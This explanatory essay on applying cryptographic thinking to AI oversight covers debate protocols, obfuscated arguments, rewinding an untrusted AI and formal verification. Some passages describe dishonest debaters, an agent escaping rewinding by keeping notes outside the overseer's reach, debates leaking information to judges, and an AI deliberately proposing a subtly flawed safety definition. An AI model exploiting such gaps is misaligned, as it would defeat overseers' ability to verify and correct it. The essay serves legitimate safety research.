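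In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides and a person judges. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. A second AI says that one function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes what a library does at one step. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. A person can settle the argument by checking the version number, without understanding the program.

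The original theorem about debate allowed both AIs unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, a liar can include a false step that nobody can find. Suppose Alice claims that 10,403 is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to 101 into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. A quick test shows Bob that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal a factor, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false but not which. Here he could find it by trial division (10,403 is 101 × 103), but he couldn't if the prime factors had several hundred digits each. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it has also appeared in experiments.

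*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoided the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. An honest debater with limited computing power can then win, even against a dishonest one with unlimited power. But the full argument may be enormous, and debate was attractive because nobody would have to write it out.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed what Bob has to do:

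1. Alice gives her answer and splits the question into a few subclaims.
2. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice's score is proportional to Bob's error, provided she named its direction correctly. In the example with 10,403, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each has a 10% chance of being false. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so the claim she picks is probably true. If it is, Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and she gains little. Bob only needs to produce probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, which is the idea Goldwasser and Micali used to define security.

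But Bob's answer would also defeat an honest Alice whose number really was prime, if she used the same argument. She needs an argument that can survive a few errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε,

Pr[the conclusion changes] ≤ ρ × ε

For the ten intervals, ρ is 10 because a single wrong answer always overturns the conclusion and is equally likely to be any of the ten. Suppose instead that the question is whether most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

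With d rounds, an honest Alice who has stable arguments can expect a score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). For any Alice, honest or not, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average score to

Pr[her answer is right] / ρ^(d+1) + η

Rewarding the score therefore rewards being right. Bob can make η smaller by using more computing power, but the amount he needs also grows with the number of subclaims q, by a factor of 2^(3q). This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each split can produce only a few subclaims.

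The guarantee also requires that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim in her argument and that the human judgments at the end are sound. It holds on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on what Alice is doing. The protocol rejects a true answer that has no stable argument, which is safer than accepting a false one. The first version of the theorem, which defined stability using conditional probabilities, was wrong, and Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error. This fits Rogaway's experience that first attempts at complicated definitions usually contain bugs.

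*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed two of these conditions. In its protocol, Alice states which subclaims are true, and Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors or picks a subclaim to debate. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her. If most papers don't, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has a better than one in four chance of catching her. If she had claimed only 50 papers, just one of those claims might have been false, and his chance would have been 1 in 50. But he could then have won by showing that her argument was too sensitive to errors.

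If the debate goes three levels deep, Alice's full argument contains 99³ claims, or nearly a million. Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false one in each debate, so 300 debates expose her with a probability above 99%. This holds for each question separately, and honest play succeeds whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better while treating human judgment as a black box. Debate therefore helps little with arguments that depend on every step, such as mathematical proofs, but computers can check many of those.

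### Rewinding an AI

Debate still needs one of the two AIs to argue honestly. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider this assumption particularly worrying and ask whether an overseer could question a single untrusted AI instead. Cryptographers have known since the early 1990s how a weak verifier can check a powerful prover's claim about a long calculation. The method writes yes and no as 1 and 0, then replaces them with other numbers and asks what the calculation would give. But a person asked a yes-or-no question can't say what the answer would be if "yes" were 7.

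Others had already proved that no such method works for every calculation that consults an oracle. If the result depends on every human answer being right, the overseer has to check all of them. Chen and colleagues therefore mainly studied robust calculations, whose result stays the same if a small share of the answers are wrong. If that share is 5% and the AI reports a wrong result, more than 5% of the human answers it relied on must be false, and checking 60 at random finds a false one about 95% of the time. According to Li and colleagues, this robustness is a special case of the stability that debate requires. Two lines of work arrived at nearly the same condition, which suggests that the condition is important in itself.

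*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) identifies an advantage that overseers have and cryptographers usually lack. Someone who runs an AI can save its state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask something else. The AI can't remember the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit its first. It has to answer as if it had written down the whole calculation beforehand.

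The method needs no cryptographic assumptions and works even against an AI with unlimited computing power. In a small experiment, the judge was a simple program that recognizes handwritten digits. The overseer typically asked it about 76 questions to check calculations that would otherwise have taken up to 67 million. But the guarantee fails if the AI can store notes somewhere the overseer doesn't rewind, as an agent with internet access might.

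None of these theorems shows that a particular AI is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists four claims a developer would have to defend: training has come close to an equilibrium of the debate game, the system rarely errs at such an equilibrium, its error rate doesn't rise after release, and errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome. The theorems address only the second claim. A system that errs once in a thousand actions makes a thousand errors in a million, so the last claim excludes any task where a single error would be catastrophic.

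### Networks that nobody designed

Cipher designers choose every step and publish it so that others can analyse it, while neural network developers choose the network's layout and training data. Training then sets billions of numbers that nobody chose. As a result, Yudkowsky's critic points out, swapping two neighbouring layers of a network does little harm, and doubling its size often helps. Swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol, however, usually produces nonsense or a serious flaw.

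This tolerance for changes doesn't help anyone prove what a network will do. Barak suspects that the methods networks learn are inherently messy, so any description simple enough to understand would be wrong too often for safety. Nobody has proved that AES is secure either, but it is a short published procedure with one narrow job. Cryptographers have spent decades attacking that same procedure, while developers replace their networks every few months.

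Overseers can avoid much of this difficulty by treating the network as the adversary. A security proof analyses the protocol, which people design, and never has to analyse the adversary. Debate, rewinding and Dongol's fence around an agent's tools all treat networks as the adversary.

Steve Omohundro similarly proposes requiring an AI to write a program for its task, together with a proof that the program meets stated safety requirements. If the AI couldn't supply the proof, it would not be allowed to act. People often object that no method can verify every possible program. Omohundro answers that designers only need to verify programs written with verification in mind.

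### A system without a boundary

A security game has a fixed list of what the adversary can see and do. Side channels fall outside that list, and engineers try to close them one at a time. For an AI that writes software, sends emails and talks to people, most of what matters happens outside any list that someone could write in advance.

Omohundro and Max Tegmark nevertheless hope to extend formal verification to the physical world. Formal verification means proving, with a computer's help, that a program or circuit meets its specification. Under their plan, a machine that makes DNA would not run without a proof that its product was safe.

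One critic compares this with the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to rule out design errors in part of the landing system, but their proof did not cover the descent itself or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

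The critic thinks the DNA machine is a much harder case, because it requires predicting what a new virus does inside a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and an infection can last for years.

Omohundro replies that a proof doesn't require a simulation. For a weight on a frictionless spring, the energy of motion and the energy stored in the spring always add up to the same total E. If the spring's stiffness is k, the weight can therefore never move further from its resting point than

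√(2E / k)

This limit holds forever, and nobody has to calculate the weight's path. Engineers can also use ranges certain to contain the true values and prove that no value in those ranges is dangerous.

Omohundro is right that a bound can be much easier to find than a prediction. But this bound assumes that nobody pushes the weight, and an adversary would push it. In Rowhammer, an attack Omohundro himself uses as an example, an attacker reads certain memory cells over and over to flip bits in neighbouring cells and extract secret keys. A proof about the program wouldn't prevent this, because the program's specification assumes that memory changes only when the program writes to it.

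His remedy is to model the electrical behaviour of the memory as well, then have AI rewrite programs so that they provably never use the dangerous patterns. More generally, he wants designers to state which class of adversaries a proof covers and to model each layer those adversaries could reach. This is a sensible plan for chips, locks and cryptographic software, where people can specify exactly what must not happen. It is much less convincing for DNA or persuasion. Knowing the laws of physics isn't enough to identify which sequences are harmful, and nobody has written a specification of harm that a proof could use.

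Developers can also create a boundary by limiting what an AI may do. An AI that can only return a proof to a checking program has very few ways to affect anything else. But most useful systems have to communicate with people, and a channel to a person is hard to restrict. Holland, Zhu and Xue explain in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) that even a debate that ends in the correct verdict can convey other information to the judge.

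### Decades of survivable failures

Cryptographers made mistakes that the world could survive, and they learned from them. When Merkle and Hellman's cipher failed, and when web servers leaked for 28 years, researchers found out more about what their definitions had to cover. Barak makes a similar comparison with aviation, which took 50 years to cut its death rate per kilometre by a factor of about a hundred, and he doesn't think AI developers have that long.

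AI researchers do have current models to study, and these already fail in informative and mostly harmless ways, as in Google's training run. Barak expects more advanced systems to be largely scaled-up versions of today's, so that lessons from current models carry over. Others reply that today's systems are safe because they are weak, and that the first serious failure of a strong one may leave no chance to revise the definition. How much cryptography's history can guide AI research depends heavily on which view is right.

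AI might also make up for lost time by doing the research. In 2024 Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as someone with a doctorate by 2026. AI has since gone well past that by refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Guan and colleagues cite a follow-up that uses the refutation to solve the mathematical problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography in less than exponential time. Omohundro's hope that proofs would become easy to produce looks much more realistic than it did in 2024.

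The famous results of 2026 answered questions that people had already stated exactly. The refutation came with a computer-checked proof, so people didn't have to trust the AI that found it. Nobody has stated the problem of misalignment that exactly, and a computer can't check whether a definition of deception captures what people are worried about.

AI can still help with definitions, mainly by attacking them, as Sloan attacked the original version of semantic security. AI agents could look for systems that meet a proposed definition of honesty but are plainly dishonest, and might find flaws in days that would take people years, as they did in cryptography. Checking the proof by computer would also have exposed the error in the first theorem about prover–estimator debate, though it would not have shown whether the arguments people care about are stable.

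Faster research doesn't guarantee faster adoption either. Barak notes that researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a widely used hash function, in 1996 and had practical attacks by 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020. He also expects developers to deploy powerful AI throughout society before any AI can do safety research better than people, so there may be no pause in which to apply its results.

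Choosing a definition is also the step where an untrustworthy AI could do the most damage. Lipton showed that every function satisfied Popek's formula for a secure operating system. An AI could have proved at once that Popek's code satisfied the formula, and a computer would have accepted the proof. If an AI suggests a definition with a subtler fault of this kind, by mistake or on purpose, people have to find the fault by thinking about what the definition allows.
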